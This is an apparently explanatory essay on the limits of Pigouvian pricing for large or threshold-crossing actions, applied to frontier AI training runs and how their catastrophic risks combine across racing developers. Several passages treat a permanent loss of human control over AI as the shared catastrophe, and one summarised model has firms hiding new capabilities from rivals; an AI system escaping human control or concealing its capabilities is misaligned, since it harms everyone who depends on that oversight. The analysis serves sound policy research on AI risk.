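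Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that dividing line with 500 students in groups of ten and a threshold whose expected value was always 150.

| Chips needed | Prediction | Groups that avoided the loss, out of 10 | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | cooperation | 8 | 98% |
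| 145 to 155 | cooperation | 4 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | collapse | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | collapse | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | collapse | 0; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 ended success altogether. The theory predicted the direction well but not the amounts, since players beyond the dividing line should have given nothing but gave a good deal, mostly the cheap chips. The results for the narrowest and widest cases are the same as in 2012, which suggests that the 2014 paper reused those groups instead of running them again.

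Later work broadly agrees. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such games and finds that groups coordinate well around a known threshold but fail when it is uncertain, although they still cooperate more than they do with no threshold. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, unknown thresholds lower cooperation, but studies disagree on whether knowing the odds matters.

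McBride (2003) showed that for many kinds of belief about the threshold's location, wider uncertainty raises contributions if the shared benefit is valuable enough and lowers them if it isn't. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, if the loss were €100 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 105 chips, and a group facing a threshold range of 100 to 200 could sustain 200 chips, more than the 150 it needs when the threshold is known. McBride's experiment only moderately confirmed his predictions, but people contributed more when they thought their contribution was more likely to be pivotal.

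These games had no regulator and no price. In the 100-to-200 version, each chip beyond the first 100 lowers every player's chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so it is worth €0.20 to each player and €2 to the group, but it costs the buyer €1. With a Pigouvian bounty of €1.80 per chip, equal to the benefit to the other nine players, each player would gain by buying all 20 chips, and the group would reach 200 and avoid the loss.

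A regulator could find this bounty step by step. At 77 chips, one more chip does not change the chance of the loss and is worth only €0.45 to the others, but a €0.45 bounty is enough to sell all the cheap chips. The group would then have 100 chips, and the next calculation would give a bounty of €1.80.

Countries have no authority above them to pay such a bounty. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended trade restrictions, like those in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, against countries that stay out of a treaty, so that a country loses more by staying out than it saves by free riding.

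## Actions too large for a marginal price

Under a Pigouvian price, the charge for an activity is its amount times the harm of one unit. If an action is large enough to change the harm per unit, the charge is wrong even when the regulator has measured marginal damage correctly. For example, the plant that added 50 units under an uncertain threshold paid 250 for an expected harm of 375.

The right measure for an action too large for a marginal price is its incremental damage, which is total harm with the action minus total harm without it, with everything else fixed. Using incremental rather than marginal damage matters most for a lumpy, or all-or-nothing, action. A firm can run a furnace for an hour more or less, but it cannot build a tenth of a furnace and then decide whether to continue at the new price.

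### The size of the error

Suppose total activity is e without the action and the action adds Δ. Expanding the damage function around e gives

D(e + Δ) − D(e) ≈ D′Δ + ½D″Δ²,

where D′ is marginal damage at e and D″ is the rate at which marginal damage changes as activity grows. A price set at e collects the first term and misses the second. As a fraction of what the price collects, the error is about

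½ΔD″/D′.

The sign depends on the curvature of the damage curve. The price set beforehand is too low for the whole action if marginal damage is rising and too high if it is falling. An action counts as marginal if the ratio is close to zero, meaning that the damage curve is nearly straight over the range the action covers, whatever the action's size in dollars.

If damage is again e²/2, existing emissions are fixed at 5 units and a proposed plant would add 4, the ratio is ½ × 4 × 1/5, or 0.4, so the harm should be 40% more than the plant pays. The plant raises damage from 12.5 to 40.5, an increase of 28, but pays 20 at the price of 5. A regulator who expected the plant to open might instead set the price at 9, the marginal damage with the plant running, and charge it 36.

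| Price per unit | Plant pays | Harm | A plant worth 24 to its owner | A plant worth 30 to its owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 28 | opens, and society loses 4 | opens, and society gains 2 |
| 7 | 28 | 28 | stays out | opens, and society gains 2 |
| 9 | 36 | 28 | stays out | stays out, and society forgoes 2 |

The price of 7 is right for both plants because it is the average of marginal damage over the plant's whole range, from 0 to 4 units, but marginal damage is 5 when the plant is closed and 9 when it is open. A regulator who keeps resetting the price to measured marginal damage therefore never settles on one. At a price of 5, the plant worth 30 opens and marginal damage rises to 9. The regulator raises the price to 9, the plant closes, and marginal damage returns to 5. Moving the price only halfway each time delays the closure but does not prevent it. The same happens with any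 plant worth between 20 and 36. The cycle occurs because the plant can choose only 0 or 4 units, even though damage is convex throughout.

If the plant could grow one unit at a time and the regulator updated the price after each step, the plant would pay 5 + 6 + 7 + 8, or 26. Smaller steps would bring the total closer to the correct charge of 28. Marginal prices can therefore add up to the correct charge only when the owner can divide the activity.

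The error is reversed when marginal damage falls as emissions rise. In the earlier case where marginal damage was 8 − E/20, an action that raised emissions from 40 to 80 units would do 200 of harm. The polluter would pay 240 for it at the price for 40 units and 160 at the price for 80 units.

The formula is an approximation, accurate only when the curvature stays roughly constant over the action. For the plant that added 50 units, it predicts an expected harm of 500 instead of the true 375, because expected marginal damage rises over the first half of the plant's range and falls over the second. At a known jump, the formula gives no answer, because marginal damage is zero on both sides even though an action that crosses the jump causes all of the harm.

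### How much and whether

A firm that pollutes decides how much to emit and whether to operate at all. *Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs* (Collinge and Oates, 1982) gives an efficiency condition for each decision. The value of the last unit of output must equal its full cost, including the harm to others, and the total value of the firm's output must be at least its total cost. A price equal to marginal damage satisfies the first condition, but in general it satisfies the second only if marginal damage is constant over the firm's own range of emissions.

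In the first worked example of a Pigouvian price, the firm paid 25 for damage of 12.5, and a fixed cost of 20 closed it. That price violated the second condition by overcharging, but a price can also undercharge. Suppose a firm with the same gain, 10e − e²/2, faces marginal damage of 8 − e/2. Marginal gain equals marginal damage at 4 units, where both are 6. At a price of 6, the firm gains 32, pays 24 and causes damage of 28. With a fixed cost of 6, it makes a profit of 2 and stays open, although society would be better off by 2 if it closed.

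Subsidies separate the two decisions even more sharply. Paying a firm 5 for every unit by which it cuts emissions below 10 gives it the same reason to choose e = 5 as a tax of 5, since each extra unit of smoke loses it 5 in subsidy. But because only operating firms receive the subsidy, it also makes operating more attractive. In the convex example, a firm with a fixed cost of 55 would never open without a policy, because its gain is at most 50. With the subsidy it collects 37.5 + 25 = 62.5, so it opens and emits 5 units. In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn describes the result for a whole industry, which has too many firms, each too small, and possibly more pollution than without the subsidy.

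The overcharge nearly disappears if each polluter is small. Suppose a hundred firms emit 0.05 units each, for the same total of 5. Each pays 0.25, and if one closed, damage would fall by 0.249. Every firm therefore pays almost exactly for the harm it adds, even though together they pay 25 for total damage of 12.5. Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, interprets the difference as rent on the environment's scarce capacity to absorb waste, like the rent on land. On this view the excess payment does not distort entry, because one small firm's arrival barely changes the rent. Spulber limits the result to small polluters.

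A large entrant may also push other polluters to cut back, an effect that incremental damage leaves out. Collinge and Oates counted the cost of those cuts as part of what the entrant imposes on society and thought that earlier studies had missed it. Suppose that the 5 existing units come from a firm whose gain is 10e − e²/2. When the 4-unit plant enters, it is best for society if this firm cuts back to 3 units, which makes total emissions 7. Damage rises by 12 and the existing firm gives up a gain of 12, so the plant costs society 24, instead of the 28 it would cost if the firm did not adjust. The plant would pay 20 at the price before entry and 28 at the price after it. One price or the other would still misjudge plants whose gain lies between 20 and 28, a range half as wide as before.

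### The number of firms

For an industry, the question of whether to operate becomes one of how many firms there should be. Carlton and Loury (1980) argued in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities* that a tax per unit of output generally leads to the wrong number. In their model, identical firms enter until profits are zero, and competition drives each to the size with the lowest average cost. A tax per unit raises average cost by the same amount at every size, so that size stays the same. The tax can change the number of firms but not their size, and the government would need to control both.

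Their illustration was a steel furnace that pollutes when it starts up, however much steel it then makes. To put numbers on it, suppose a firm's production cost is 8 + q²/2 for q units of steel, and it releases 10 units of smoke on start-up and 1 more for each unit of steel. Each unit of smoke does harm of 1. Average production cost is lowest at 4 units of steel, but average cost including the harm from smoke is lowest at 6, because a larger firm spreads the start-up smoke over more steel.

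| Charge | Steel per firm | Price of steel | Full cost to society per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per unit of steel | 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 per unit of steel | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 per unit of steel and 10 per firm | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The tax of 1 equals the harm from one more unit of steel, but under it steel sells for less than its social cost and there are too many small firms. The higher tax corrects the price but leaves the firms too small. Carlton and Loury proved that adding a suitable lump sum per firm to the unit tax always makes the outcome efficient. The lump sum is a charge if average damage falls with output at the efficient firm size, as it does here, and a subsidy if average damage rises. No lump sum is needed if total damage depends only on the industry's total output.

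Robert Kohn replied in a 1986 comment that a tax on pollution leads to the best long-run outcome without any lump sum. According to Wikipedia's *Pigovian tax*, Carlton and Loury answered that they had been discussing a tax on output, and that each kind of tax works in some cases. The steel example supports Kohn's claim about a pollution tax, since a tax of 1 per unit of smoke costs each firm 10 + q, the same as the last row of the table. Spulber concluded more generally that the problem was what the government taxed, not a shortage of policy instruments. He added that an output tax, with or without a lump sum, gives firms no reason to treat their waste or switch to cleaner inputs.

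*A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms* (Kohn 1985) uses a two-industry model to confirm that an emissions tax can produce the optimal number of firms. The tax cuts the polluting industry from about 173 firms to 128, while each remaining firm's output grows from about 112 units to 128. The model assumes that emissions are proportional to output, which makes a tax on emissions equivalent to a tax on output. *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm* (Kohn 1986) examined official US emission factors and found that proportionality was the norm, with ships' diesel generators an exception. For three pollutants, emissions per gallon of fuel seemed to fall and then rise with the generator's size, although Kohn drew each curve through only three points.

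The argument matters in practice because governments usually tax something other than pollution. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf reviewed actual policies in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution* and found few if any true taxes on pollution. Under the parameters they considered plausible, a tax on output brought less than half the gain of a tax on emissions.

Carlton and Loury, like Kohn, treated the number of firms as if it could vary continuously. But if a firm is large enough that its entry would noticeably change marginal damage, its emissions tax bill again differs from the harm it adds, and the marginality ratio measures by how much.

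### Projects that change an economy's growth

Cost-benefit analysis of public projects makes a similar approximation. An analyst adds up a project's yearly net benefits, giving less weight to a dollar in years when people are richer. These weights are in effect marginal prices, since they reflect the value of the last dollar of consumption, so they are correct only if the project leaves people about as rich as before.

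Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, call a project non-marginal if this approximation fails. Here the curvature is in the utility of consumption, and it depends on η, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For consumption c, the ratio becomes −½ηΔ/c. If η = 1, a project that adds 10% to a year's consumption is worth about 5% less than the marginal calculation gives. If η = 0, the marginal calculation is exact for a project of any size.

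One of Dietz and Hepburn's two cases is the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam in Laos, completed in 2010. The World Bank estimated net costs of up to $240 million a year during construction and net benefits of up to $250 million a year afterwards, when the country's consumption was about $2.5 billion. Dietz and Hepburn compared the standard calculation with a direct comparison of welfare with and without the dam. For η up to 1.5, the standard calculation gave the right verdict but a value far from the true one. For η between 3 and 3.75, it gave the wrong verdict, whether the weights came from the economy without the dam or with it. The 4-unit plant has the same difficulty, because the price before and the price after can both give the wrong answer.

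The other case is a worldwide programme to hold atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, one and a half times its preindustrial level, over the 200 years from 2005. Dietz and Hepburn used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, and discounted future utility at 1% a year.

- With η = 0.5, the marginal calculation was off by $25 trillion, about 30% of the programme's true value. World output at the time was about $70 trillion a year.
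- With η = 1, a very common choice, the programme was worth slightly more than it cost. The marginal calculation gave a negative value on two of the three growth paths that an analyst might take the weights from, including the one that researchers often used.

The dollar error in the second result was small, and Dietz and Hepburn cautioned against trusting such models on small differences. The 30% error is harder to dismiss. Dietz and Hepburn also reported that 62 of the 103 estimates of the value of cutting carbon in a 2005 review by Richard Tol fixed the discount rate without regard to the size of the programme. Fixing the rate this way is reasonable for valuing one more ton, provided the analyst has the right growth path, but not for valuing a programme meant to change that path.

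### Whether every project is small in a large economy

Whether a project is small depends on whose consumption the analyst counts, which complicates the common objection that these cases are rare because almost every project is small in a large economy. In the classic test, given by the economists Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen in 1972, a project is small if the range of its net benefits is small compared with total consumption. The Laotian dam fails this test within Laos but easily passes it for the world as a whole.

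For an externality, Δ should be compared with D′/D″, the distance over which marginal damage would double if it kept rising at its current rate, rather than with total consumption. With damage of e²/2, this distance equals e, so the relative error is half the proportional increase in total emissions. A power station that adds a thousandth to the total therefore causes an error of 0.05%, even if it costs billions of dollars to build. The objection holds where, as here, many sources contribute to a total whose damage rises smoothly.

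Marginal-damage pricing fails where the slope of the damage curve changes over a short range, however large the surrounding economy is. The mill that sends 12 units of smoke onto the laundry does harm of 40, but it would pay 120 at a price equal to marginal damage in clean air, and nothing at a price equal to marginal damage with the smoke. In the shallow-lake model, a phosphorus load 3% above the best one is enough to flip the lake, although the farms responsible may be a tiny part of the national economy.

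Arrow's point that small indivisibilities average out applies to the lumpy choices of many separate firms, which can add up to an almost smooth total. It does not justify a marginal price for a single action that crosses a threshold by itself, because nothing smooths the effect of that action.

Conversely, a very large action can be marginal. If the threshold for a loss of 500 is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units, expected damage rises in a straight line over that range. A plant that takes emissions from 70 to 90 raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points. At a price of 5 per unit, it pays 100, which equals the expected harm it adds. If the regulator instead knows that the threshold lies between 90 and 110, a plant that takes emissions from 80 to 100 adds expected harm of 250 but pays nothing, because marginal damage was zero when the price was set. Both plants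 add the same emissions and risk the same loss, but expected damage rises in a straight line only over the first plant's range. For the same reason, the cost of a frontier training run does not determine whether it is marginal.

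## How the risks of separate training runs combine

Several developers train frontier models at once, so whether one run is marginal depends on the total damage from all the runs. Even a developer that knew exactly how dangerous its own run was could still not know how much it adds to the total danger. Nobody has measured these risks, so all the percentages here are illustrative, including those from published models.

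Economists have studied the same question for public goods. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) noted that they had traditionally treated the supply of a public good as the sum of what each person provides. He described two other rules, a weakest-link rule in which the supply equals the smallest contribution, as with the strength of a chain, and a best-shot rule in which it equals the largest, as when any one person's success secures a prize for the whole community. The harm from AI could likewise be a sum across models, or it could depend on a single model.

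### Harms that add up

The simplest case is like carbon dioxide emissions, where each tonne does almost the same harm whoever emits it. Suppose each of five runs has a 10% chance of causing its own accident, which would cost other people 100, and all five accidents could happen. Each run then adds 10 to expected harm, whatever the other developers do, and the five together add 50. A charge of 10 per run works well because it stops a run worth 8 to its developer and allows one worth 12. The regulator can set this charge without knowing how many other runs there are.

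In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model one developer selling an AI system to many households, where the external harm to each household is proportional to the number of users. Their examples of such harm include fraud, false information and political polarisation. They find that Pigouvian taxes still fall short of the best outcome because developers and regulators may disagree about the risks, and the regulator cannot observe what a developer believes. This problem is unrelated to the shape of the damage.

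Evidence would support this form if the number of incidents rose in proportion to the number of models or users, and each incident did as much harm as it would have done alone. If the harm comes from use, as in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, a charge on training compute would not track it, because a model that nobody uses would be charged despite doing no harm.

### Independent chances of one catastrophe

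Adding the risks no longer gives the total if every run risks the same catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI, because that can happen only once. If five runs each have an independent 10% chance of causing it, the chance that none does is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the total risk is 41%, not 50%. The fifth run adds only 6.6 percentage points, because there is already a 34% chance that one of the other four causes the catastrophe.

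Suppose the catastrophe would cost other people 100 and each run is worth 8 to its developer.

| Runs | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm added by the last run | Total benefit | Total benefit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 19% | 9 | 16 | −3 |
| 3 | 27.1% | 8.1 | 24 | −3.1 |
| 4 | 34.4% | 7.29 | 32 | −2.39 |
| 5 | 41.0% | 6.56 | 40 | −0.95 |

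The regulator now charges each developer exactly the expected harm its run adds, given what the others are doing. If nobody else is training, a developer would pay 10 for a run worth 8, so nobody starts. If all five are training, the charge falls to 6.56 each, so all of them continue. Both situations are stable, although five runs are worse than none by 0.95.

For a single large plant, incremental damage was the right charge. Here a regulator can apply it correctly and still remain at the worse of the two stable outcomes, because the charge measures the harm from one run, while those outcomes differ by five runs. A sixth run of the same kind would reverse the ranking, making all six better than none, with a benefit of 48 and an expected harm of 46.86. But a regulator who started with no runs would still charge 10 for the first one, so nobody would start a run that brings a benefit of only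 8.

As in Starrett's argument, losses are limited. Expected damage cannot exceed the loss from one catastrophe, so it must flatten as the risks accumulate.

The flattening is easiest to see in terms of hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds up the hazard over time. A cumulative hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a loss of L gives expected damage of

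L(1 − e^(−H)).

Hazards add across runs, although probabilities do not. A run with a 10% risk contributes a hazard of about 0.105, so five such runs contribute 0.527, for a combined risk of 41%. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and H is the total hazard, the slope of expected damage is Le^(−H), which is largest when there is no other danger. In an AI Futures Project example that Gan uses, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if AI advances at full speed from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. At that level, the slope is a quarter of what it would be in a safe world. A regulator who first measured marginal damage in the middle of such a race would therefore set a low price because the danger was already so high.

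Dangers other than training runs also reduce the risk that a run adds. If there is a 50% chance that something else will destroy everything the run puts at risk, a run with a 10% chance of destroying it adds only 5 percentage points to the total risk. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found that a society facing several possible catastrophes cannot evaluate each one separately, because averting all of them may not be worth the cost even if averting each one alone would be.

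How much this matters depends on the size of the risks. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Adam Elga agreed that the dependence makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero, and called it modest for risks below 10%. With five runs at 0.1% each, the last adds 0.0996 percentage points, so treating the risks as additive is almost exact. With two runs at 10% each, the second adds 9 points instead of 10. With five runs at 10% each, the last adds about a third less than it would alone.

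The trap also depends on what the catastrophe destroys. The table assumes that developers keep their 8 whatever happens. That could be true of a severe but limited disaster, but not of one that ended civilisation. Suppose instead that society starts with 100, each run adds 8, and the catastrophe destroys all of it. Four runs leave an expected total of 0.656 × 132, or 86.6, and a fifth lowers it to 82.7. A developer who paid for the full added harm, including the risk to the other runs' benefits, would therefore not start the fifth. Whatever each run is worth, the expected total may rise at first, but once it starts to fall it keeps falling. If each run is worth 15, for example, the best number is three. The exact charge then can't leave developers stuck at a worse number of runs, because every successful run increases what the next one puts at risk.

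Failures with different causes at different laboratories would be evidence that the risks are independent, meaning that learning of a failure at one laboratory would not change the estimated risk at another.

### When only the most capable model matters

The risks might instead have a common cause. If all five developers rely on the same method to keep their models under control, and that method has a 10% chance of failing, either all five runs fail or none does. The total risk is then 10%, the same as for one run. The exact charges differ widely between the two cases, even though each run has a 10% risk in both.

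| How the risks combine | Expected harm from all five runs | Harm added by each, given the other four | Sum of the five charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate accidents | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Independent chances of one catastrophe | 41 | 6.6 | 32.8 |
| One common cause | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Even a perfect safety assessment of each run would not give the regulator the right charge, because that charge also depends on whether the runs would fail together.

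When the risks of separate runs have a common cause, the first run can also show other developers whether a shared method works. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the timing of AI deployment and finds that a race to the bottom is more likely when firms' technologies are more closely correlated. It also finds that firms may wait to learn from rivals' experiments, so that too few enter. A charge for harm alone would ignore the benefit of what other developers learn from a run.

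The danger may instead depend on the highest level of capability that anyone has reached. Suppose the leader's model carries a risk of 20%, the runner-up's 18%, and the others less. The total risk is 20%. Without the leader it would be 18%, so the leader adds 2 points and each of the others adds nothing. If two developers tie at 20%, neither adds anything, because the other's model alone would keep the risk at 20%. With a loss of 100, the exact charges would total 2 with a single leader and 0 with a tie, although expected harm is 20 in both cases. If the third model carries a risk of 15%, the tied leaders could reduce the total risk by 5 points by both stopping, but neither could reduce it by stopping alone.

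James Lester made this objection in 2023, in a comment on a proposal by Sammet and Wale to tax the data that developers use for training. Carbon taxes make sense, he wrote, because 1,000 motorists do 1,000 times the harm of one. But the first company to train a new generation of model raises the risk by advancing the frontier, and later companies with similar or weaker models add less. He argued, before GPT-5 existed, that once it was released, charging $1 billion for a model as powerful as ChatGPT would not affect the risk either way. He suggested a levy on models at least 30% the size of the best existing one, and described the details as purely illustrative. He acknowledged that his argument relied on the intuition that danger depends mainly on size relative to the state of the art.

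That intuition is weakest when developers take different amounts of care. If the runner-up has poor safeguards, its model may be more dangerous than the leader's, and the total risk then depends on the most dangerous model rather than the largest.

When two developers are tied for the lead, marginal damage has no single value, because a small advance by either raises the risk but a small retreat by either leaves it unchanged. This problem is not a form of nonconvexity. If risk rises linearly with capability, the risk from the most capable model is a convex function of all the developers' capability levels together.

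Suppose both developers are at 18%, and moving to 20% is worth 0.8 to each. If one moves alone, it adds expected harm of 2 and pays 2, so neither moves. If both have already moved, neither adds any harm given the other's choice, so neither pays and both stay at 20%, although their combined gain of 1.6 is less than the harm of 2. Charging each developer 1 for the move would keep both at 18%. Like Arrow's personal prices, the two charges add up to the full harm. A regulator who charges each run for what it adds, with the others fixed, would not set these charges.

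Voluntary restraint may do better here than a charge on added harm. If risk depends on the most capable model, safety depends on whichever developer holds back least, which makes restraint a weakest-link good. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and underprovide best-shot goods more. Contributors to a weakest-link good cannot rely on others to make up for giving less, because anyone who gives less than the rest lowers the level everyone gets. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly confirmed both predictions in experiments.

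Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a similar conclusion for AI. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their capabilities, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster while both firms are below the threshold. Above it, the hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the hazard is low, the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study is for both firms to race. If it is high, pacing, in which the firms hold back, is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so firms in the same circumstances could do either. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

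The choice between this form and independent risks depends on what happens when a second laboratory reaches a level another has already reached. In his work on risk ceilings, Gan distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, from state hazard, the danger during each month that a model of a given capability exists. If the second laboratory's step is as dangerous as the first's was, the risks accumulate. If the first laboratory's experience makes the step safe for everyone, or if the harm has already become possible, only the leader's step matters. Incidents involving follow-on models could therefore provide evidence, depending on whether they are of new kinds or only kinds the leader's model has already caused.

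### When a run changes what rivals do

The calculations so far hold other developers' choices fixed, but developers respond to each other. One developer's run may lead a rival to train sooner or spend less on safety. It may also persuade a rival to give up, or replace a run the rival would otherwise have done. The run's full effect includes these responses.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, for teams that don't care who wins, to 1, for teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

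If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(en)

whenever that is below 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, four teams choose a safety level of 25%, so the risk of disaster is 75%. Five teams choose 20%, and the risk is 80%. Only one team wins, so if the others did not react, a fifth team with the same safety level as the rest would leave the risk at 75%. The entire 5 points come from the other teams' decision to cut their precautions, and a charge for the fifth team's direct contribution would be zero.

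Adding teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only teams of low ability take risks, and the winner is less likely to be one of them as the number of teams grows. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the model's formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which each laboratory chooses what share of its compute goes to capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, a catastrophe destroys what every laboratory stands to gain, and safety research always takes 5% of compute. Gan assumes that if all laboratories choose the same share, the total hazard does not depend on how many there are, so adding one affects the risk only by changing the shares. When the number of laboratories rises from two to three, the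 share each puts into capability research rises from 11% to 50%, and the risk rises from 53% to 75%. In an alternative version, each laboratory brings a fixed hazard of its own. The shares can then fall as laboratories join, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, from one to five laboratories.

The model also separates the effect of a laboratory's own restraint from the effect of its rivals' response. If one of the three cuts its research share to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would have fallen only to about 61%. So about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from the laboratory's own restraint and 4 from its rivals' response. A rule binding all three to the same low share would reduce the risk to 6%.

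When one of three laboratories makes a small change, its rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's example and an assumed speed of racing, not from data on real laboratories.

Competition can also keep firms racing when they expect the race to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or surpass people at a wide range of tasks. Splitting the same resources among more firms raises both speed and risk. If the market is large enough, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.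 Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win. This is the single-catastrophe problem from the firm's point of view, because the firm compares racing with staying out while its rivals still race.

In these models, everyone shares the catastrophe. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that developers who skip safety steps move faster but risk a setback that affects only them. Each developer therefore already has a reason to weigh the setback, and it causes no external harm to price.

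A charge on compute may not even make a race safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it raised to the power β, and safety with its own compute raised to the power α. Safety also falls as performance rises, at a rate θ. If developers are identical, a higher compute price reduces the risk only if

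θ > α/β.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a higher price makes every developer halve its spending on both safety and performance. If θ = 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%, because the weaker models are much easier to make safe. If θ = 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the lost safety work matters more than the reduction in performance. Jensen and colleagues found this condition by solving many numerical cases, not by a general proof.

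The condition holds whether every developer brings an independent risk or only the winner can cause a disaster, but some other results depend on which is true. Suppose two developers disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and their beliefs differ enough, subsidising the developer who thinks safety is harder is better than subsidising the other. This is not always true when the risks are independent, so a regulator who misjudged how the risks combine could subsidise the wrong developer.

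The charge on a training run should account for rivals' responses when the rivals don't pay for the harm of their own runs. Suppose a run does expected harm of 5 and leads a rival to start another that also does 5 and is worth 2 to the rival. If the rival pays nothing, the right charge for the first run is 8, which is 5 for its own harm plus the net loss of 3 from the rival's run. If the rival has to pay 5 for its own run, it doesn't start, and the right charge for the first run is 5. Responses therefore matter most when some rivals are beyond the regulator's reach, for example in another country. They can also reduce the right charge. If an untaxed rival would do an identical run whenever the first developer held back, the first run would add no expected harm.

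Researchers disagree about whether countries respond to each other's training runs by speeding up or slowing down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two states that weigh the advantage of being first against the risk of harming both by deploying an unsafe system too early. RAND, a US research organisation, built a model meant to be neutral in the policy debate and concluded that incentives will probably continue to favour acceleration. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument for racing, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a run's contribution to the total risk is larger than its direct harm.

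In the behavioural experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took into account what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This suggests that even a safe training run can raise the risk by leaving rivals behind. But the participants were playing a simplified game, and a laboratory may respond differently.

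Better evidence would show developers changing their training schedules or safety work after learning of a rival's run. It would also have to rule out a common cause, since a new generation of chips could lead several laboratories to start large runs at about the same time even if none was responding to the others.

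## Whether one frontier training run is a marginal contribution

The argument that a single frontier training run makes only a marginal contribution to AI risk has four premises.

1. Capability and risk grow smoothly with training compute.
2. Each run is small beside all the others.
3. If one developer held back, another would soon train an equivalent model.
4. The training run is the activity that does the harm.

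If risk grows smoothly and each run is small, a regulator can charge every developer the same rate per operation, as it would for smoke. The claim about replacement goes further and implies that the right charge is close to zero, because even a dangerous run adds little harm when the danger was coming anyway.

### Capability, compute and risk

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, measures overall capability by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the highest score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months. Each doubling has therefore come with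 about 6 more points.

A linear trend in capability does not imply a linear trend in harm. If every extra point on the index adds the same amount of risk, each doubling of compute does too, so each extra operation adds less damage the more compute a developer already uses. If risk doubles with every 6 points, the gain from one doubling of compute, then risk is proportional to compute and a constant price per operation is correct. If risk doubles faster than that, damage is convex. Nobody has measured which of these is true, and the index can't be used to tell because it doesn't measure harm.

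The index depends on training methods as well as compute. Compute grew at about the same pace before and after reasoning models appeared, but the frontier has gained 14 points a year since then, while non-reasoning models have gained only 6. The new training method therefore raised the rate of improvement. Some large runs have also produced relatively small gains. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes Grok 3 and Grok 4, which used unusually large amounts of compute, as probably inefficient for their size. It estimates that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's comparable o1 used ten times as much. On those estimates, if developers were charged per operation, the total charge for o1 would have been ten times that for R1, although their abilities are broadly similar.

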